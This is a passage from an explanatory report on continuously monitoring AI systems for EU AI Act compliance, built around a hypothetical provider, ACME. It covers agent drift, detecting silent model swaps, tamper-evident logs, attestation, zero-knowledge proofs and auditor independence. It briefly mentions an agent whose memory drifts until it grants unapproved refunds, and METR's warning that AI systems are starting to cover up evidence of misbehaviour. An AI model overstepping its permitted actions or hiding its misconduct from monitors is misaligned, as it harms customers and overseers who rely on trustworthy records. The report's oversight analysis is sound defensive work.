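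Limits on the results don't fully show what the tool is learning. Recruiters who have seen its ranking tend to follow it, so training on their decisions could make the tool more confident in its mistakes. Article 15 requires providers of learning systems to address such feedback loops, so at least some of the data should come from recruiters who haven't seen the ranking.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that providers should document whether learning changes the copy that customers are using, and how human corrections affect it. For example, if each of 50 employers has a copy that learns separately, ACME soon has 50 different tools, and testing one provides little evidence about the others.

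It would be simpler to collect new data continuously but release an updated version once a month, after it has passed a fixed set of tests. The tool would adapt more slowly, but ACME would have one identifiable version at a time and could return to the previous one. Nightly learning would need a strong justification in recruitment, where it takes months to find out which answers were right.

### Agents whose tools and memory change

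An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with limited human involvement. Suppose ACME lets its support assistant look up orders and issue refunds, and gives it a memory that lasts between conversations. The assistant's behaviour can then change without any update from ACME or its supplier.

Nannini and colleagues separate three situations. An agent is operating normally when it chooses between tools on a documented list, looks up documents or uses what a customer wrote earlier in the same conversation, if the provider tested and documented these behaviors in the initial assessment. Changing the model's weights after release may count as a substantial modification, unless the provider foresaw and tested the change. The hardest case is gradual drift, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or accumulates memories that alter what it does. For example, ACME's assistant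 might record that a manager once approved a refund without a receipt, then start offering such refunds to everyone.

A drifting agent doesn't fit the Blue Guide's test for software. Under that test, a product becomes a new one if three conditions hold: an update changes its functions or performance in a way the manufacturer did not anticipate, the hazard changes or the risk increases, and someone makes the modified product available. Nannini and colleagues point out that a drifting agent may have had no distinct update and no new release. Article 43(4) largely solves the missing release, since it applies even if the same deployer keeps using the system. But without a distinct update, there is still no particular day on which someone has to ask whether the agent has become a different system.

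They recommend saving the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. Without these snapshots, a provider can't distinguish real drift from the random variation in a language model's answers. ACME could run 200 test requests with the memory from the day of the assessment, then repeat them with today's memory and everything else unchanged. If the assistant grants 12 refunds with the old memory and 31 with the new one, the change in memory is very probably the cause.

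The snapshots raise a privacy problem because the agent's memory contains customers' data. Nannini and colleagues cite guidance from Spain's data protection authority that agents' memories should have strict retention periods and allow people's data to be erased. If ACME also erases a customer's data from its snapshots, it can no longer reconstruct exactly what was in the agent's memory. Testing with invented customers would avoid some of the privacy problem, but it wouldn't reproduce memories that built up in real use.

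Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot legally be sold in the EU. Their reasoning is persuasive, since a provider can hardly show that its agent complies if it can't tell whether the agent still resembles the one it assessed. But they described this as the legal position in April 2026, and the July amendment postponed the technical requirements for the listed high-risk uses until December 2027. Their conclusion is better read as a warning about what will apply then. They also report that the draft standards don't cover agents that discover new tools, build up memory across sessions or delegate to other agents.

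### When a supplier changes the model

Providers who rent a language model may not know which version they are using. Punzi and colleagues describe a recruitment system that uses an outside model to extract facts from CVs, turn them into lists of numbers (vectors) and score each applicant by how closely the vectors match the job description. Replacing that model could affect all these stages. If the system had stored the vectors of older CVs and the supplier then changed the model that produces them, old and new applicants would no longer be comparable, even if the new model were better in every way.

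Choosing a dated version of the model helps, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. Behaviour can also change while the version stays the same, and a customer who tracks only the version name would not detect this. Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults degraded some of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration.

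ETSI's nested assessments would let ACME see a supplier's new results, but only if the supplier took part and noticed the change. Otherwise ACME has to look for changes itself, from outside the supplier.

#### Comparing two versions through an interface

Language models usually give varying answers to the same question, so one changed answer proves nothing. ACME can instead compare two sets of answers. On the day of its assessment, it sends a fixed list of prompts several times each and saves the replies. Later it sends the same prompts again. It then scores the similarity of each pair of answers to the same prompt, for example by the share of positions at which both have the same character, and calculates

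difference = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new answers)

If nothing has changed, old and new answers resemble each other about as much as answers within each set do, and the difference is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among old answers, 0.60 among new answers and 0.55 between old and new. The difference is then 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this, software shuffles the old and new labels for each prompt and recalculates the difference 1,000 times. If only 8 of the shuffles give 0.10 or more, the model behind the interface has probably changed.

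Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing*. With about ten answers per prompt, their test had a median 77% chance of detecting the alterations they tried. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial interfaces that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Those models are long out of date, so the result doesn't indicate how common such differences are now. The researchers had Meta's original weights to compare with, but for a closed model, ACME has only the answers it saved. It can detect a change since it saved them but can't confirm which model produced them.

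*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests of the text alone are poor at detecting subtle substitutions, such as a compressed copy of the same model or a swap that affects only some requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) used the probabilities that some interfaces report for each possible next word or word fragment. Its test could detect a single step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it works only where suppliers reveal those probabilities.

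A very sensitive test will also react to harmless changes, such as new processors. ACME should therefore respond to an alarm by rerunning its own leak and accuracy tests to check whether the change matters. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, since the model may have changed in ways that ACME's prompts don't reveal.

### Two schemes for deciding what to retest

*Governance-as-Code* monitors five signals of change: a shift in the system's outputs over 24 hours, changes to the document collection since the assessment, edits to prompts, changes to small add-on components of the model, and new capabilities found in monthly tests. Each signal leads to one of the three responses described earlier, which range from an automated robustness test to a full reassessment.

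Comparing the current documents with those at the assessment catches small updates that add up. But the comparison uses a fingerprint, so correcting one typo triggers it just as replacing the whole collection would. The mildest response may also measure the wrong thing, because the framework's robustness tests consist largely of simulated attacks and could miss a rise in made-up answers like the one that followed the chatbot's rebuilds. The five signals don't cover tools, permissions or memory, so agents would need additional signals.

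Srivastava's register of evidence validity starts from the evidence. For each item, the provider states in advance which parts of the system it depends on and whether the dependence is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a part changes, the provider classifies the change by size and looks up the consequence:

| Size of the change | If the dependence is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
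|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until someone repeats the test, though it may support the existing authorisation until a deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved". Evidence also expires on a set date, even if nothing has changed.

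Srivastava labels the register as proposed and unvalidated. Its rules don't cover the accumulation of many patches, and he advises organisations to set their own limit on these. The provider also decides whether a change is minor or major, which brings back the discretion that Kwon and Casper criticise. The register's advantage is that the provider declares the dependencies before it knows which retests would be inconvenient. The two schemes could be combined, using the signals from *Governance-as-Code* to detect changes and Srivastava's register to determine which tests to repeat.

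#### One update, four pieces of evidence

ACME could apply the register to its rewritten instructions. It would classify the change as major because the summaries now contain much more of each customer's own text.

| Evidence | Dependence on the instructions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate, from a sample of outputs | Critical | Invalid |
| The scanner finds 80% of leaks, from 100 invented tickets | Relevant | Retest |
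| Log entries are complete | Peripheral | Review, in case longer summaries get cut off |
| Only authorised staff can open the logs | None | Still valid |

ACME has to draw a new sample of outputs and can't count the 6,450 from before the change. It can keep its evidence about log access because nobody changed the permissions that access depends on. If ACME had called the rewrite a patch, it would only have had to review the old leak rate.

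Providers can also assume too many dependencies or too few. In Srivastava's invented example, a customer service agent can issue refunds, and a separate server blocks any that exceed a limit. A major update to the language model voids the evidence that the block works. That looks stricter than necessary, because the server rejects large refunds whatever the model writes, and the test sent oversized refund requests directly to the server.

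Missing a dependency is more dangerous. The longer quotations may contain more phone numbers in formats the scanner doesn't recognise. If the scanner now finds only half of the leaks, a measured rate of 0.3% means the assistant is over the limit. But if ACME hadn't listed the instructions as a dependency of the scanner test, ACME would still correct the measured rate with the old figure of 80% and report that the assistant complies.

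## Why should an outsider trust evidence that the provider produces?

In ETSI's method, ACME runs the scanner, stores the results and writes the report. An airline that buys the support assistant therefore receives a leak rate of 0.3% that ACME could have adjusted in its own favor. Even an honest company can lose a log file or scan the wrong version. Anyone relying on the figure needs answers to four separate questions, and most techniques provide only one or two of them.

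| Question | What could be wrong with the 0.3% | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone alter the record? | ACME measured 0.7% and changed it before the auditor arrived | A hash chain with outside timestamps |
| Is the record complete? | ACME ran the scan three times and kept the best result | Records that somebody else holds |
| Did it come from the system in use? | ACME scanned the outputs of a more careful version | Hardware attestation or zero-knowledge proofs |
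| Did ACME measure the right thing? | The scanner doesn't recognise foreign phone numbers | An outsider who examines the metric and runs other tests |

### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, like the fingerprints that identify versions of a model. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry changes its code and all the codes after it.

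A toy formula shows the principle. ACME starts with a code of 1 and calculates a new one each week:

new code = remainder of (7 × previous code + leaks found) ÷ 97

| Week | Leaks found | Code | Code if ACME changes week 3 to 4 leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | 9 | 42 | 37 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 67 |

If ACME later changes the 9 leaks in week 3 to 4, the final code becomes 67 instead of 5. An outsider can't detect the change from the chain alone, because ACME can recalculate all the codes so that the chain looks consistent. ACME can't hide the change this way if it sent the 5 to an outside timestamping service at the end of week 4. The service signs the code together with the date, without needing to see the log. An auditor who recalculates the chain in December gets 67, compares it with the signed 5, and knows that someone has changed an entry.

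ACME could get around the toy formula by also changing week 4 to 37 leaks, which brings the final code back to 5. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find altered records that produce the same final code.

If ACME gets a timestamp only once a month, it has up to a month to rewrite an entry. It could also keep an accurate chain and one altered to look better, get timestamps for both, and show the auditor only the altered one. To prevent this, the auditor can accept only codes that ACME has published under its own name in a public register, where a second chain would be visible.

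ETSI requires secure storage, timestamped results and integrity checks, but it doesn't call for a hash chain or for timestamps from an outside service. The time on its sample report, 09:15 on 1 August 2025, could come from ACME's own clock. An outside timestamp would be easy to add.

The AI system itself might also tamper with the record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat monitoring tools as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If ACME's assistant can issue refunds, it shouldn't be able to write to the log that records them.

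### Why the chain can't reveal what nobody logged

Suppose the scan in week 3 finds 9 leaks. An engineer blames a bad sample, discards the result and scans another, which contains 4. Only the second result enters the chain. The codes are consistent and the timestamp is genuine, so every check succeeds.

To notice a gap, an auditor needs to know what the record should contain. ACME can help by numbering its scans and logging the start of each one before it knows the result. A scan that started but has no result then needs an explanation.

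Records outside ACME's control are stronger evidence. If the supplier of the language model billed ACME for 42,000 requests in July and the log contains 40,000, then 2,000 are missing. The airline can also compare the log with its own count of tickets. Vasarhelyi's software used a similar equation to check bills. The comparison works because two organisations counted the same events for different reasons.

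The engineer can still try the scan on a copy of the data and start the official one only if the result is good. The remedy is to let somebody else choose the sample.

### Hardware attestation

ETSI's sample report identifies the system as "TicketClassifier v1.4", a label that anyone could have typed. Hardware attestation replaces the label with a statement signed by a computer chip. It relies on an enclave, a shielded part of a computer whose memory even the owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change.

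Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for cases in which the provider won't reveal its model and the auditor won't reveal its test questions. For ACME, it would work like this:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that contains the software's fingerprint and the public half of the key.
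2. ACME and the auditor check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published software. Both now know that the key belongs to an enclave running the agreed program.
3. ACME encrypts its model and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The enclave runs the tests and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that links it to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
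5. When customers use the model later, an enclave loads it only if its fingerprint matches the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

The fifth step is the most useful for continuous monitoring because it connects the audit to the model that customers use. A customer who receives a bad reply could also show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

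#### What the prototype cost

The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they had to compress the model.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
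| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from working without a GPU, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times on GPUs that support enclaves, but they left that for future work.

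For ACME, speed would be a bigger problem than cost. If each of the 8,600 outputs it requires uses 300 tokens, the whole sample costs about $150. But a single enclave would take 16 days to produce the sample, so a weekly check would require at least three enclaves.

#### What an outsider still has to assume

Everyone involved has to trust the enclave's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. ACME could repeat the audit on hardware from different makers so that the auditor can choose which signature to trust, but ACME's model would then leak if any one of those enclaves failed.

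Compression is another weak point. If ACME audits a compressed model and sells the full one, a signed statement can show that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The signatures also cover only what runs inside the enclave. If the assistant's document collection or leak filter is outside the enclave, ACME can change it without changing the fingerprint.

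### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced a reply without relying on a chip maker. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that creates such proofs for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider that commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it:

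1. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. A customer sends a prompt. The provider runs the model and returns the reply together with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
3. The customer's software checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model.

It may seem odd that a short proof can vouch for billions of calculations. Many systems of this kind translate the calculations into polynomials. If the provider cheats at any step, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a check at one random point will almost certainly expose the difference:

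chance of missing it ≤ *d* ÷ number of possible points

With a degree of one billion and 10³⁸ possible points, the chance is at most 1 in 10²⁹. The provider mixes in extra random numbers so that the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

Such proofs used to be too slow for large models. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still described them as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the new prototype handles Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens per second on one GPU. That is 60 times the speed of the enclave prototype, on a model 50 times as large. The comparison favors FlashProve, which had a GPU and a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the progress is still remarkable.

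Proving a reply still adds a large computing overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times. Proving every reply would be impractical for a support assistant, but ACME could prove 1% of them for roughly twice its normal computing bill. The auditor would have to pick those replies at random after ACME had sent them, and ACME would have to keep whatever it needed to reproduce them. If ACME had secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of the replies, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

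A proof of this kind shows only which model ran. ACME could commit to a model that leaks phone numbers and still produce a valid proof for every response that leaks one. For the proof to count as evidence of compliance, an auditor also has to run the leak tests on the committed model.

### Checks that need an outsider

Letting an outsider draw the sample solves the problem of the engineer who tries the scan first. ACME timestamps the full list of July's outputs before the auditor chooses some at random. Even a fairly small sample can expose serious misreporting. If the auditor rereads 300 outputs that ACME marked as clean and finds no personal data, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the outputs marked clean contain any. This check would catch a scanner that misses most leaks, but the sample is too small to confirm the 0.5% limit.

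ETSI lets an auditor's software collect results and evidence automatically through an interface, but the value of this access depends on what the interface delivers. If it delivers only leak rates that ACME's software has calculated, the auditor just receives ACME's claim sooner. To check that claim, the auditor needs the outputs, so that they can run a different scanner and compare. The auditor should also be able to look at the data without asking first, because each request hints to ACME what the auditor suspects.

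An auditor can also act as a customer and submit tickets through the ordinary web form, with phone numbers in formats that ACME may not have thought of. The auditor needs new numbers each time, because once the tickets are in ACME's logs, its engineers can adjust the scanner to catch those particular numbers.

An outsider is most needed in the choice of metric. The rules for FedRAMP's assessors, who review providers' measures and the code behind them, are a good model. ACME gains if its assistant passes, so it is badly placed to decide that 0.5% is acceptable. The airline could set the limit in the contract instead. That would help but not fully solve the problem, because the leaked phone numbers belong to the airline's customers, and the airline may care more about the price.

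#### ETSI's self-assessment path

ETSI calls independence a "fundamental requirement", even for internal audits, but its safeguards do little when a provider assesses itself. Comparing a measurement with a threshold is objective, but the provider chose both the metric and the threshold. Public summaries probably wouldn't reveal that ACME's logs and outputs share one limit. ETSI also counts the option of third-party assessment as a safeguard, but that option adds nothing if the provider doesn't use it.

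ETSI allows self-assessment, as the AI Act does for most providers of high-risk systems, so it is not unusually lenient. Self-assessment can still find real faults, and a large company could make it more credible by letting an internal audit department that reports to the board decide the thresholds, though ETSI doesn't require this. A self-assessed "conformant" status is therefore best read as a well-documented claim by the seller.

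### What METR saw at Anthropic

A recent investigation of Anthropic shows that an outsider can learn a lot from internal data, though little of it may reach the public. The investigation concerned the speed of the company's research rather than legal compliance, but the problem of trust is the same.

In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

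In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had much less reason to think so. Internal access doesn't fully explain METR's scepticism, because in May METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

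METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding about fifteen interviews and studying data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark scores alone gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed them, so the other evidence mattered.

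METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's account of it.

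Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and defended them as commercially necessary. This is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to competitors. But outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary without seeing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic also influenced what METR could examine. It could decline requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its conclusions depend on Anthropic's records being complete and accurate.

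METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from the company and declined it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but it can't do this kind of work without access, and it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect that access. A legal right of access would remove this pressure.

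Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the text noted it. But the report investigated AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, a topic that may involve fewer trade secrets than the speed of research.

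### False compliance reports

Buyers of compliance reports may have to trust an auditor who did hardly any work, whereas METR's readers have to trust a careful evaluator. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain security certificates, of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

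The accusation rests partly on leaked drafts. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports (auditors' reports on a company's security controls) in which the conclusions already appeared in the drafts. Infinity Compliance also reports an allegation that many of Delve's supposedly live connections to customers' systems were manual uploads, such as screenshots.

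Delve denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", and the company attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. The business magazine Inc. covered the dispute and reported that some customers were leaving. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) discusses what the claims would mean "if accurate". The claims remain allegations, and neither publication presents them as proven.

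Templates could explain why two reports share most of their wording, but not why an auditor would draw conclusions about tests that nobody had run yet. Timestamps from an outside party could help settle such a dispute by showing whether the conclusion existed before the test results. Live access would also have let a customer's customer tell a working connection from an uploaded screenshot. IANS points out that companies that relied on flawed certificates could be liable, so buyers have a reason to ask for both timestamps and live access.

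In a similar case in financial auditing, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the audit firm BF Borgers in May 2024 with failures that affected more than 1,500 company filings. It found that staff had copied old working papers and changed the dates. The firm paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. A timestamp on the copied papers would have been genuine, since the firm did create those files on the new date, so someone had to compare them with the previous year's papers to detect the copying.

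### Personal data, trade secrets and deleted logs

Giving an auditor more access exposes the customers' data to more people. In a leak check, ACME can't solve this by blacking out names and phone numbers before handing over the summaries, because those are what the auditor is looking for. An enclave could help, because the auditor's scanner could read the full text inside it and release only the number of leaks. The auditor would still need to read some summaries in person to find out what the scanner misses, perhaps on ACME's premises and without taking copies.

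Trade secrets are a little easier to protect, because an auditor can often test a model without knowing how it works. When the auditor does need confidential details, METR's arrangement is a reasonable minimum. The provider may withhold evidence from the public, but the auditor may reveal that the provider did so and whether the audit's conclusion depends on that evidence.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with later checks. In ETSI's leak example, ACME keeps its evidence for 180 days. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is 181 to 184 days. The example doesn't break that rule, because the support assistant probably isn't high-risk and the 180 days apply only to measurement results. But a company that applied the same 180 days to the logs of a recruitment tool would delete them one to four days too early.

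With either period, an auditor who came once a year could check only about half of the year's results. ETSI's sales forecasting example keeps evidence for 365 days. This is more practical, and it is easier to justify because the evidence consists of statistics rather than customers' messages.

ACME doesn't have to keep everything for the same length of time. If it builds its hash chain from the fingerprints of log entries, it can delete the entries and keep the fingerprints. An auditor can still confirm that nobody has removed or reordered anything in the chain. However, a plain fingerprint of a phone number isn't safe to keep, because a ten-digit number has only ten billion possibilities and a modern graphics card can try them all in seconds. ACME should therefore mix a long random number into each entry before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the entry.

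The auditor could also come more often, drawing a random sample every three months while the logs still exist. It could then check the whole year while keeping only a few hundred tickets under its own control.

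## Who would act on the results, and what would it cost?

In 2028, when the AI Act's duties apply to ACME's recruitment tool, the tool fails a check. ACME has set a limit of 3 percentage points on the difference between the rates at which the tool overlooks qualified men and qualified women. This week the tool overlooked 4% of qualified men and 9% of qualified women.

### From the alarm to a withdrawal

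| Step | Who decides | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | ACME | No set procedure or deadline |
| Correct the fault | ACME | Immediate action once ACME has reason to think the tool doesn't comply |
| Tell others | ACME | Notice to distributors and deployers, and to the authority if the tool presents a risk |
| Stop using the tool | Each employer | Suspension if the employer has reason to think the tool may present a risk |
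| Order a correction, withdrawal or recall | The national market surveillance authority | A deadline of at most 15 working days |
| Restrict or ban the tool | The same authority | Provisional measures if ACME's response is inadequate |

ACME first checks whether the alarm is genuine. It can look for errors in the records behind the 9%, test the measuring software, and repeat the measurement on new applications. It can't take months over this, because a provider must act immediately once it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system doesn't comply, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. One alarm from a test that often raises false alarms may not be reason enough, but a second failure on new data probably is.

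ACME set the 3-point limit itself, so exceeding it doesn't automatically break the law. A provider with strict limits will have more failed checks than breaches of the law. If ACME decides that a confirmed failure is still lawful, it should write down why, because an inspector will ask.

If the tool doesn't comply, ACME can repair it, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it. Returning to the previous version is usually quickest, but that helps only if the fault came from an update and not, for example, from women starting to describe their experience in words that are new to the tool.

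ACME must tell the authority if the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Discrimination clearly qualifies. Gaps in the logs may not, so an authority that relies on these notices will hear about only some of the failures. (If the fault also counts as a serious incident, the separate reporting deadlines apply.)

The notice to employers may have a bigger effect than ACME intends. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers must suspend use of the tool as soon as they have reason to suspect a risk, and a notice that it overlooks qualified women gives them that reason. Many employers would therefore have to stop using the tool before ACME had finished repairing it.

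artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* sets out the authority's part. If the authority has sufficient reason to suspect a risk, it evaluates the tool against all of the Act's requirements, so a notice about unequal error rates can lead to questions about logs and documentation. It can then order a correction, withdrawal or recall. If ACME doesn't do enough in time, the authority restricts or bans the tool in its own country and informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries' authorities must also restrict the tool.

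Fifteen working days is a short time to prove that a repair worked. Even if the repaired tool misses exactly 4% of qualified men and 4% of qualified women, ACME needs about 730 of each to show with the usual confidence that the gap is under 3 percentage points. It may have to run old applications through the repaired tool and confirm the result on new ones later.

Paperwork requirements are much easier to enforce. The European Commission's *Article 83* page lists formal failures, such as a missing declaration of conformity, registration or technical documentation. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an authority can quickly act against a provider that has no plan, but showing that a plan is bad takes far more work.

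### Should a failed check stop the system automatically?

Software could suspend a system as soon as a check fails, or a person could review the alarm first. Immediate suspension makes sense if

*p* × *B* > *S*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *B* is the harm a real breach would do during the review, and *S* is the harm from stopping the system for that time.

The value of *p* can be low. Suppose the system is in breach in 20 weeks out of 1,000, and the weekly test detects 90% of breaches but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks. The test then raises 18 real alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of alarms are real. Immediate suspension is then worthwhile only if a breach would do nearly four times as much harm as stopping the system.

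Suspending an AI system can do a lot of harm when people depend on the service. Suppose a benefits office uses one that handles 2,000 claims a day and refuses 300 of them. A real breach would cause 20 wrongful refusals a day, and a review takes one day. If the office suspends the system at every alarm, each suspension delays 2,000 claims and prevents about 5 wrongful refusals on average, or roughly 370 delays for each wrongful refusal prevented. A day's delay matters to someone whose rent is due, but a wrongful refusal can take months to overturn.

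The office could reduce this conflict by letting the system keep approving claims and sending only the refusals to staff. This would delay at most 300 claims, or about 56 for each wrongful refusal prevented. A partial suspension like this will often be better than suspending the system fully or not at all, if somebody has designed it before the alarm.

Automatic suspension suits actions that are hard to reverse but can be interrupted with little harm. ACME's support assistant could lose its power to issue refunds as soon as a check fails, since most customers can wait a few hours for a person to issue one. However, anyone who can make a check fail can also switch off the function. A hostile customer might do this by sending hundreds of tickets full of invented phone numbers.

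The deployer's duty to suspend the system has no exception for essential services. The benefits office may have some discretion after one unconfirmed alarm, but it must suspend the system once a risk is confirmed. It therefore needs trained staff who can take over the system's work, and it has to pay them even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### What practitioners report

Organisations that already monitor AI systems don't seem to have settled who should act on what they find. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes one practitioner asking, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

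The report collects experts' views and doesn't measure how common each problem is, so a listed barrier can be based on a single remark. It also contains no cost figures. The workshops took place before ETSI published its specification, so the complaint that standards are missing is now partly out of date. Still, several findings are directly relevant to whether continuous compliance monitoring is feasible.

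The difficulties with compliance monitoring mostly concerned what to monitor, whereas people were more worried about how to check whether a system still works. This fits the evidence that translating a law into metrics is harder than running the software, although the participants and papers covered compliance relatively little. One participant said that every use needs its own metrics, which prevented their organisation from building a general monitoring platform.

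Developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information needed to monitor an AI system. Companies may not know which AI tools their staff use on personal accounts. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its privacy promises to business customers may also forbid sharing. An organisation could therefore lack the data to calculate its metrics, even if the metrics themselves are excellent.

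Participants also doubted that companies have enough reason to monitor. One said that customers have to want monitoring, or they won't pay for it. Another asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Participants mentioned the cost of comprehensive monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff, and one warned that an organisation without enough experts could become overconfident. This seems a particular danger with automated checks, because a dashboard looks the same whether or not anyone understands it.

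The open questions include who should monitor, how often, and how monitoring differs from an audit. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" If specialists disagreed about this in 2025, a contract that promises only "continuous monitoring" commits the seller to very little.

### What one metric costs

ACME's support assistant gives a rough idea of the cost. As calculated earlier, ACME needs about 8,700 outputs to show that a true leak rate of 0.3% is below the 0.5% limit. If each output takes two minutes to read, checking one metric for one period takes 290 hours and costs $11,600 at an assumed $40 an hour. Doing this weekly would occupy more than seven people full-time.

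Using a judge model is much cheaper. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the assistant produces 40,000 outputs a month, and each check uses 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, checking all of them costs about $195 a month at that price. A model ten times as expensive would cost less than $2,000.

But ACME also needs people to read everything the judge flags, to remove false alarms, and a random sample of what it passes, to estimate how much it misses. The table assumes that the true leak rate is 0.3%, that the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of clean outputs, and that ACME wants at least a 90% chance of passing.

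| Method | Outputs people read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 8,700 | 290 |
| Judge that finds half of the leaks | about 5,300 | about 180 |
| Judge that finds 80% of the leaks | about 3,200 | about 105 |
| Judge that finds every leak | about 1,700 | about 57 |

With the 80% judge, the total cost falls from $11,600 to about $4,400. Part of the saving comes from covering the whole month's outputs instead of a sample. Even a perfect judge leaves 57 hours of reading, because ACME can't know the judge is perfect without checking. Nearly all of the remaining cost is people's time, so cheaper models won't reduce it much further.

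#### Ten subgroups

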